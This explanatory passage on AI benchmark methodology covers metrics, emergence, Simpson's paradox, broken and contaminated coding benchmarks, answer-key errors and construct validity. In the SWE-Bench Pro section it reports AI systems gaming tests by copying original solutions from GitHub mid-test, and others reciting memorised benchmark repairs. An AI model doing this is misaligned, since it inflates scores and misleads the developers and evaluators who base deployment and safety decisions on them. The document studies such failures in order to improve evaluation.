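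The operator can fix part of this by converting each forecast into power before scoring it. The cost of an error in power depends on the price of replacement electricity at that hour, so he may also want to convert the error into money. Each conversion makes the metric more relevant to his decision and less useful to other people. A ferry company reading the same forecast, for example, cares about the difference between 15 and 16.

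### How a metric can shape a trend

The choice of metric affects trends as well as single scores. Language systems produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a system gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A grader that requires an exact match passes the answer with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the exact-match score rises only from 0.1% to 3%. At 0.80 it is 11%, at 0.90 it is 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would conclude that the ability was missing for a long time and then arrived suddenly, even though the accuracy per token had improved steadily.

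A dispute that began in 2022 centred on this arithmetic. Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, had collected tasks on which small language systems scored at about chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller systems lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This worried people concerned with safety, because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning.

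In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo asked in a paper title whether emergent abilities were "a mirage". They took arithmetic problems on which the GPT-3 family of systems had seemed to improve abruptly with size, and rescored the same outputs by how many tokens had to change to reach the right answer. On this measure, the improvement was smooth. With larger test sets, they also found that the smaller systems did better than chance, at rates too low for a small test to detect. They then looked through BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence came from two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, which give no partial credit. Finally, they used harsh metrics to make abilities seem to appear suddenly in image systems, where nobody had reported emergence.

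Wei answered that same year that people often want exactly what the harsh metric measures, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared systems by their training loss, which measures how badly a system predicts the next token. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then began to climb. Metrics with partial credit showed the same pattern, so a harsh metric can't explain the pattern on those tasks. Also in 2024, Schaeffer and a different group of colleagues reported that a system's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probability it gives to the particular wrong options as well as to the right one, and that the probabilities of the wrong options are hard to forecast.

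The mirage argument therefore accounts for many of the sudden jumps reported in 2022, but probably not all of them. Its title also overstates what it shows, because a jump in exact match can matter in practice. If a payroll office needs all ten digits of an account number to be right, a rise in exact match from 35% to 90% greatly changes what the office can use the system for, even if accuracy per digit rose smoothly. Exact match is the better guide for the office, although accuracy per token is better for forecasting next year's systems.

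### Humanity's First Exam

A user who needs many correct answers in a row faces the same arithmetic. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a benchmark of easy questions to measure this kind of consistency. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, began with elementary mistakes by AI systems that people had shared on social media. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and sorted it into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or doing basic sums. For each skill they then wrote new "seed" prompts, and kept a seed only if it met three conditions:

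- It tested a single skill.
- At least one of five systems, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four attempts.
- Reviewers found it simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading system to fail.

That left 321 seeds. The finished benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the skills. Each family consists of a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). One public prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

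Kelly and colleagues tested 18 systems. The five best answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try, better than the human raters. On the benchmark's main measure, family pass^4, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five succeeded at least once on every family, scoring 100% on the matching measure, family pass@4. Across all 18 systems, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

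These figures depend on the exact definition of family pass^4. As Faisal explains it, a system gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four attempts, 16 right answers in total. The published scores rule out the other possible reading, a single attempt at each of the four prompts. Under that reading, a system that gets at most 4% of its answers wrong would fail at most 16% of families and score at least 84%, but the lowest of the top five scored 80.5%.

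The fall from about 97% of single answers to 85.8% of families is surprisingly small, because completing a family takes 16 right answers. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a system would complete only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best system, got 97.8% of single attempts right. With independent errors, it would have completed 70% of the families, but it completed 92.4%.

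The errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families. Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong, and by definition all of those answers fall in the 7.6% of families it failed. In those families it got an average of 29% of its answers wrong, or between four and five of the 16. If the errors were independent, a failed family would typically contain only one. Astra is therefore much more like the steady system described earlier than the erratic one.

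Because the errors cluster, a user can try to find out where they occur instead of having to check everything. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. Rojas (2026) gives the breakdown in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*: 31% of the wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% miscounted objects. But 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) contain an image, so prompts with images would account for more than half of the errors even if they were no harder than text.

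Rojas also observes that a system with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most tasks that have many steps, because small error rates compound. At 97% accuracy per step, a system fails more than half of 23-step tasks, again assuming that errors are independent. It should do better than this if it handles every step in the task reliably, and it will do worse if even one step is of a kind it often gets wrong. An average over all kinds of step doesn't show which tasks contain such a step.

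The researchers kept only seeds that at least one system had already failed, so the 85.8% also does not estimate how systems perform on easy questions in general.

### Averages over different groups

An overall pass rate can hide a weakness on one kind of letter, as the manager's first table showed. Separate results for each kind reveal the weakness, but only for kinds she has thought of and recorded. For example, if nobody had noted which letters were handwritten, she would not notice that a system failed all of them.

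An average can also rank two systems in the wrong order, even when one is better in every group. Suppose that after its test, the lamp company tries two of the systems on real post for a week. The clerks trust System A more, so they send it most of the refund requests, which are harder.

| Kind of letter | System A passed | System B passed |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
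| Refunds | 280 of 400 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All letters | 375 of 500 (75%) | 420 of 500 (84%) |

System A did better on both deliveries and refunds, yet it is nine points behind overall. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. A real example is a British comparison of kidney stone treatments published in 1986. Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive procedure for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%), because surgeons had used it on most of the large stones.

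Each system's overall rate depends on both how well it handles letters and which letters it received. The manager can compare the systems on equal terms by weighting their results by the same mix of letters. The week's post contained 500 delivery letters and 500 refund requests, so each kind gets equal weight. System A then scores 82.5% and System B scores 75%.

The paradox can't occur in a test where every system answers the same items and every item counts equally, because they all face the same mix of items. This is an advantage of a shared test set over records of ordinary use. The paradox can occur when systems answer different items, for example when users choose which system to ask, or when an evaluator leaves out the items that a system declined to attempt.

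Splitting the results into groups can also mislead. The manager was right to separate refunds from deliveries, because a customer decides what a letter is about before any system sees it. Suppose she had instead grouped the letters by whether the customer wrote back to complain. Bad replies cause complaints, so a system that writes many of them moves letters into the complaint group, and comparing the systems within each group would hide part of the harm. She has to know what determined each letter's group, because she can't work that out from the table of results.

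## Datasets as models of a task

The lamp company's manager can choose a sensible metric, separate refunds from deliveries, and still draw the wrong conclusion because of the letters in her test. When she treats a score on 200 letters as evidence about the company's correspondence, she assumes that the letters resemble the ones a system will answer, that the clerk's notes describe the right replies, and that the system has never seen the letters or the notes. Anyone who tests an AI system on a dataset makes the same assumptions.

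Unrepresentative letters can make the score too high or too low. Wrong notes usually make a good system score too low, although they can also let a bad reply pass. Contamination, which means that test items or their answers were in the system's training data, makes the score too high.

### Items that stand for other tasks

In the manager's test, System A passed 95% of the delivery letters, 83% of the refund requests and 40% of the letters about damaged or overheating lamps. System B passed 87%, 77% and 80%. System A had the higher overall score because few of the March letters were about damaged or overheating lamps. In December, when carriers are in a hurry and people leave their lamps on all evening, those letters might rise from 10% of the total to 30%, while delivery letters fall from 60% to 40%. If each system handled each kind of letter as well as before, System A would then pass 75%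 of all letters and System B 82%.

The manager can do this calculation once she knows December's mix, but not for letters in other languages, since she left them all out and has no pass rate to reweight.

Software companies face the same problem with SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that tests whether a system can repair real software. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as a report of a fault on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and somebody had since fixed the fault. OpenAI later helped select 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test for new systems.

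Those 500 tasks are mostly small. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), developers estimated that 196 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 need a change of only one or two lines. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a system could rewrite a company's billing software.

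Deng and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, built SWE-Bench Pro from larger jobs, whose reference solutions average 107 lines of code across four files. They also bought code from start-ups and made 276 private tasks from it. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but 15.7% of the private ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. The start-ups' code may be harder, or the public projects may have been in the models' training data, and we can't tell which from the gap alone. Either way, a start-up that relied on the public score would have expected between two and five times as many solved tasks as it got.

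An evaluator can test how well a score generalizes by collecting items from outside the dataset's original range. CORE-Bench, for example, asks AI agents to reproduce published research in computer science, medicine and the social sciences using the original code and data. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) added 19 tasks from a different mix of fields, including physics and engineering.

### Errors in the answer key

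Unlike a quiz question, which comes with its right answer, a programming task usually comes with tests, which are small programs that run the changed software and check what it does. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Few collections of real tasks meet that standard for every task.

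Let *e* be the share of items that are flawed, *s* the share of sound items that a system passes, and *g* the share of flawed items that it passes. Then

score = (1 − *e*)*s* + *eg*.

Suppose 5% of the items reject every correct answer, so that *g* is zero. A system that passes half of the sound items scores 47.5%, and the flawed items account for less than a tenth of its failures. If it passes 98% of the sound items, it scores 93.1%, and the flawed items account for nearly three quarters of its failures. The share of failures caused by flawed items rises as systems improve, so someone who studies a strong system's failures may mostly learn about the test. This happened with CORE-Bench, whose researchers issued a corrected version after systems came close to its maximum score.

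### SWE-bench Verified

A system attempting a SWE-bench task gets a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. It returns a change to the code and succeeds if the changed code passes tests the system can't see. The original programmers wrote most of these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix may fail them even if it works.

In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's makers tried to remove such tasks. In one task, a program ignored a setting called "copy", and the hidden test required a warning in the exact words that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the system couldn't read. OpenAI asked 93 developers to review 1,699 tasks, three to each task, and dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder, and GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Scores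 also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the developers had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

The screening made the benchmark fairer but less representative of long jobs. About 22% of the original tasks would take an engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the 500 selected, even though OpenAI kept as many long tasks as it could. The lamp company's manager made a similar trade-off when she dropped the letters her clerks disagreed on.

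By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the fault of the systems or of the tasks. For the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that the company's o3 system had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each task. They found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

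- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the repair. One set of tests looks for a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for something the description left out. One original repair had fixed three faults, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.
- The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous problems.

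OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it reviewed. Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because a capable system had trouble with them, and a test that rejects correct solutions causes that kind of trouble. Suppose the lamp company's clerks reread the 28 letters that System A failed and find mistakes in the notes for 14 of them. Half of those failures are then suspect, but only 7% of the 200 letters have known mistakes in their notes.

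The 16.4% is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those reliably, few of them can have tests that reject correct patches. Some could still have tests weak enough to pass a faulty patch, and an audit of failures would be unlikely to find those tests. Even the minimum is well above the 5–10% estimated earlier by the research group Epoch AI, whose *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

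OpenAI also found evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a new setting, `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software being repaired, had introduced this setting in about version 4.1. A human programmer who followed Django might know that too, but in ordinary work the repair hasn't been made yet, so there are no release notes describing it.

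To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three systems about every task in the benchmark, with 15 turns for each. Given part of one description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the repair. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a description and its repair when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, so OpenAI used another system to check that it hadn't given too much away. These examples are strong evidence that all three systems had seen some of the tasks in training, but we can't tell from them how many points this added to their scores.

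The flawed tasks offer a clue, because a system that knows only the description has little reason to choose the name `get_annotation`. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to R&D World (2026), so it failed about 23 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 82 flawed ones, it passed about 60 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Memory would explain this, but so would good guesses about how Python programmers name things, or reviewers who were too quick to call a task impossible.

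### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Deng and colleagues had designed to avoid both problems. They took its public tasks from projects whose licences discourage AI companies from training on the code, and people wrote detailed requirements for every task. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

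OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these under the supervision of a researcher, who judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%, with five engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

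Some tests were stricter than the description, some descriptions left out a requirement that the tests enforced, and others pointed the system in the wrong direction. In one task, the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. All of these defects make correct work fail. But some tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass.

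A system that passes 80.3% of the tasks fails 19.7%. About 30% of the tasks are broken, so even if all its failures were on broken tasks, the system must have passed other broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. The exact minimum depends on whose count of broken tasks we use.

| Share of all 731 tasks | Researcher with AI agents | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 27.4% | 34.1% |
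| Failed by a system that scores 80.3% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Broken but passed, at least | 7.7% | 14.4% |
| Broken mainly because the tests cover too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

Too few tasks had weak tests to explain every pass on a broken task. The system also passed some tasks with other defects, and these amounted to at least 3.6% of the benchmark on the researcher's count and 5% on the engineers'. (Some tasks had several defects, so these two figures are less certain than the minimums in the table.) A broken task can therefore still be solvable. A system may guess what the hidden test checks for, remember the original repair, or find it somewhere.

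In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some systems had copied solutions from the projects' own histories. Dan and colleagues, who include one of the benchmark's original makers, found that one system had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Such copying inflates the score in the same way as contamination, though it isn't contamination in the strict sense because the system found the answers during the test.

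The same team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Their total of 480 isn't comparable with OpenAI's estimate, because about half of these tasks had defects in the grading software or its surroundings. To check a rewritten description, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and kept it only if the engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the remaining 642 tasks, failing four. The team did not try to rule out that the systems they tested had memorised the solutions, which are all older than those systems.

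The task descriptions in the repaired benchmark are now supposed to state every behaviour that the original fix added and the hidden tests check. Real bug reports are rarely so complete. The repaired benchmark is therefore a fairer test of whether a system can carry out instructions, but a poorer model of work in which a programmer first has to find out what the user wants.

### Questions that systems had to fail

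OpenAI found a high rate of flaws among o3's failures because flawed tasks tend to end up there. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, was built entirely from failures. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how contributors tried each question on several leading systems, including GPT-4o and o1. All of the systems had to fail a question with a short written answer, and all but one had to fail a multiple-choice question, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review.

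The first published scores ran from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.5% for DeepSeek R1, and the exam's makers describe such low scores as "partially by design". Suppose a system can answer 900 of 1,000 expert questions, and the organisers keep the 100 that it can't. It will score close to zero on those 100, although it knows most of the material. (It may not score exactly zero, because a system can answer the same question differently on a second attempt.)

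This kind of selection can also exaggerate later progress. A new system that is no more capable than the old ones, but makes different mistakes, will score higher on questions chosen because the old ones failed them. The effect seems to have been small here. Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the exam and was not used to select the questions, yet it scored only 7.8%, so systems of that period probably failed many of the same questions. Most of the later rise is therefore probably real. R&D World gives 59.0% for Claude Mythos 5 without tools in June 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 74.2% for that system with tools.

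Choosing questions that systems fail also raises the share with wrong answers in the key. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with the wrong answer recorded. A system answers 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly and fails the other 190. It also fails all 50 faulty ones, because its answers don't match the key. If the organisers keep only the 240 questions it failed, 21% of those have a wrong key, compared with 5% of those submitted. Careful human review could lower this share, but the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify every solution in full.

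In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading according to the published literature, and it released a smaller set of questions it had checked (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's makers later reported that experts disagreed with the recorded answer on about 18% of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. They estimated 15.4% for the whole public exam. The counting rule may therefore explain much of the difference between 18% and 29%.

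Zhai, Wang and colleagues (*HLE-Verified*, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, keeping 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. On the items where they corrected the question or the answer, seven systems scored between 8% and 20% before the corrections and between 43% and 52% after. On the full set, the systems gained 8 to 12 points.

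There are reasons for some caution about these gains. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes one of the seven systems. They also used AI systems' answers as supporting evidence when they corrected the answer key, which could have shifted the key towards answers such systems tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, however.

### Where competent people disagree

More information can settle some disagreements about an answer. The exam's makers describe cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, or another important fact, that the others had missed. Other disagreements remain even when everyone has the same facts.

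Suppose a customer writes that her lamp failed in the thirteenth month of a twelve-month guarantee. Of ten experienced clerks, six would give her a refund and four would refuse. If the dataset records only the majority's verdict, the four clerks count as wrong, and the letter looks the same as one on which all ten agreed. If the clerks split this way on a fifth of the letters and agree on the rest, the average clerk scores 92%. A system that scores 100% has sided with the majority in every dispute, which does not make it better at the job than the clerks.

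An evaluator can keep this information by recording all ten verdicts. Which replies she should reward depends on why the clerks disagree and what the system is for. The lamp company could adopt a policy on late claims, and then there would be one right reply. Doctors often disagree about complex cases, and a manager can't settle those with a policy. A good answer to a patient might explain that doctors disagree, but a grader with a single label would probably mark it wrong.

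Many evaluators avoid the problem by leaving out disputed items, as the lamp company's manager did. Their score then measures only the part of the work on which people agree. More informatively, Zhai and colleagues published their 689 uncertain questions as a separate group and noted why each was uncertain and what kind of expert might resolve it.

### What survives in a flawed dataset

A dataset with many flawed items can still rank systems correctly. If all systems pass the same share of the flawed items, the score rises linearly with the share of sound items passed. Suppose 30% of the items are flawed and no system can pass them. Two systems that pass 90% and 80% of the sound items will score 63% and 56%. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, but a buyer who only wants the better system will still choose correctly.

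Some defects affect all systems alike. Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions for 27 tasks. Before the repair, every configuration they tried had failed the same 18 of them. Zhai and colleagues' corrections did not change the order of the seven systems on the full exam, except to break a tie between two of them. On the corrected questions alone, however, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

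The order can reverse if one system passes more of the flawed items than another. Suppose the weaker system has memorized the original repairs for half of the broken tasks. It would then score 71%, while the better system would still score 63%. Contamination and copying therefore threaten a ranking more than flawed items that every system fails.

When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, rose from 65 to 76 points on the firm's index, according to The Decoder. That put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. The new test contains different tasks, so defects in the old one may explain only part of the change.

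Even when a dataset ranks systems correctly, their scores can be too high or too low, and some decisions depend on the scores themselves. OpenAI uses results like these in its decisions about deployment and safety. Suppose a developer plans extra safeguards for any system that can solve 70% of a set of programming tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken and impossible to pass, a system that solves 90% of the sound ones will score 63%, and the developer will not apply the safeguards.

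## From a score to a claim about an ability

Even if every item in the lamp company's test were sound, the manager would have evidence only about replies to letters. The vendor of System A would like to advertise that the system understands customers. Understanding is a construct, an ability or trait that people infer from behaviour because they can't see it directly, the way a clerk can see that a reply gives the wrong refund. Reasoning, honesty and many of the other qualities that developers claim for their systems are also constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

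### Construct validity in psychology

The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* why some tests need a special kind of evidence. An employer who gives applicants a puzzle with wooden blocks wants to know whether high scorers become good workers, and he can find out by watching them work. A psychologist who wants to measure proneness to anxiety has no such outcome to check, because no single behaviour is the same thing as anxiety.

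Cronbach and Meehl's solution was to test a whole pattern of predictions. In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The high scorers may be anxious, or they may just care more about their grades. In further studies, the scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.55 with how badly a painful electric shock disrupts the students' thinking. The scores hardly correlate at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety, unlike academic ambition, would explain this pattern.

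They called the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable behaviour a nomological network. People who use different networks can't settle a dispute about a test. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean attacking people and another includes suppressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. Arguments about whether AI systems "reason" often have this form.

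A failed prediction is also hard to interpret. The test may not measure the construct, the theory of the construct may be wrong, or the experiment may have been poor. Even a successful prediction supports only some uses of a test. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Anyone who asks whether a benchmark is valid therefore has to say which conclusion it is supposed to support.

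Psychologists have not always followed this advice. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. AI evaluators can borrow the method, but they shouldn't assume that a test is sound because psychologists use it.

### Four kinds of evidence

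| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example from AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover the whole task or ability | A test of language understanding includes sentences with negation |
| Criterion | Scores go with an outcome that people can observe and care about | Systems with higher coding scores write more repairs that programmers accept |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same construct | Systems that do well on a written reasoning test also do well when experts question them |
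| Discriminant | Scores don't simply follow a measure of something else | Scores on a reasoning test don't just follow how many facts each system has memorised |

Convergent evidence can mislead on its own. Two multiple-choice tests of reasoning may agree because both reward skill at eliminating options. Cronbach and Meehl mention a data-interpretation test whose scores partly reflected a habit of answering "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the question.

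Discriminant evidence can sometimes help an evaluator put limits on what a score measures. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If its scores correlate 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in them has nothing to do with creativity. If they also correlate 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that calls for creativity, a tentative estimate is that creativity accounts for at least 0.60², or 36%. Its share is then between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but more informative than the test's label.

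### From an exam score to graduate-level reasoning

In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues propose that evaluators start from the claim they want to make. Evaluators first ask whether the claim is about something they can measure directly (a criterion) or something they can't (a construct). They then ask whether the test measured that thing. If it didn't, they ask whether the score predicts it directly or only through a construct. For example, a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad can probably also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, and anyone with the textbook can check. Concluding that the system reasons about mathematics at the level of a human expert is a much larger inference.

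Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. If a system gets 90% on 200 such questions and its developer announces that it can reason like a graduate, anyone who accepts that claim has to accept five things.

| Step | Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system answered 180 of the 200 questions correctly | A checked answer key and a record of the run |
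| 2 | It would answer about 90% of new questions of this kind correctly | Representative questions that the system had not seen |
| 3 | It would do about as well on graduate science in general | Results on other topics, and on questions without answer options |
| 4 | It finds the answers by reasoning | Questions on which a memorised answer would be wrong, and results on other reasoning tests |
| 5 | It reasons as well as a graduate | Graduates' results under the same conditions, and the system's results on other work that requires graduates to reason |

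Statistics can handle much of the second step. If the developer chose the questions at random from a large pool, the score has a standard error of about two percentage points. The third step needs content validity and what Salaudeen and colleagues call external validity, meaning that the result carries over to other settings. A system that picks the right answer from four options may do worse when it has to write the answer itself.

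For the fourth step, the developer could change a detail in each question so that the correct answer changes too. If the score fell from 90% to 60%, and the new questions were no harder, the system must have found many of its original answers by a method that stops working when a detail changes. GPQA's makers tried to separate reasoning from looking things up by giving the questions to people who could search Google. Salaudeen and colleagues regard this as a partial answer, because those people also had a time limit, which adds a difficulty unrelated to reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues also found no comparison in the GPQA paper with other tests of reasoning.

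The fifth step is easy to overlook because the exam was designed for people. A chemistry graduate who scores 90% can usually also plan an experiment and notice a broken instrument, since the same years of study taught her all three. A system may have learned to answer the questions without learning the rest. The exam could therefore measure graduates well but systems poorly, and finding out whether it does requires new evidence about systems.

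If the evidence runs out at the second step, the developer can still claim that the system accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences. Salaudeen and colleagues emphasise that people needn't throw away an imperfect test, because it can support a narrower claim.

Some users may not need a construct at all. Salaudeen and colleagues draw on Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 that psychologists should judge a test partly by its usefulness. If Olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, a textbook publisher can use the Olympiad scores without deciding whether they reflect reasoning or pattern recognition. This works for the kinds of problem on which somebody has checked the prediction. For an unfamiliar problem, it matters what the system has learned. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about counsellors, who often have to predict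 how a client will behave in a situation that no study has covered.

### How often benchmark makers supply the evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The selection started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189, and an AI system, GPT-4o mini, cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts read the 522 and chose the final 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what it was supposed to measure, where its items came from, how its makers scored the answers, and what they concluded.

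The makers of 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault. Researchers disagree about what makes a system harmless, for example, and a benchmark's makers can do little more than say which meaning they chose. But a reader who sees "harmless" in a headline and assumes another meaning will misread the score.

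The makers of 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones. (The paper's recommendations give 38.2% for reuse of benchmarks or human exams, but its results section gives that figure for exams and other existing sources.) Reused items may be less suited to their new purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score would not predict how well a system handles large ones.

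Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, a reader can't tell a real lead from a lucky choice of items. Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity.

These percentages are approximate. When second reviewers recoded 46 of the papers, their agreement with the first reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, and those may be better or worse.

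Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, as a worked example. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, although contamination has probably raised the scores. They are more doubtful that the score measures logical reasoning, because solving the problems also requires careful reading and arithmetic.

### Three claims and what remained of them

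In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka put the step from score to claim in a short formula:

*M* ∧ *A* → *I*.

*M* is the measured performance, *A* is a set of assumptions, and *I* is the conclusion someone wants to draw, which has to follow from *M* and *A* together. They recommend stating the conclusion precisely, listing the assumptions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each one, and narrowing the conclusion until the evidence supports it. They apply this to three benchmarks from different fields.

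ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Between 2010 and 2015, the best error rate in its annual competition fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. When researchers collected new photographs by the same method, the systems did 11–14% worse, so the competition's error rate doesn't show how often they misclassify images in general. The categories were also unrepresentative of the visual world, since 120 of the 1,000 were breeds of dog. The competition allowed five guesses per photograph, and a system got full marks if any of them was correct. However, the ranking of the systems stayed much the same on new photographs and on many related tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that systems that do better on ImageNet tend to be better at classifying images, and that their error rates don't carry over to other images.

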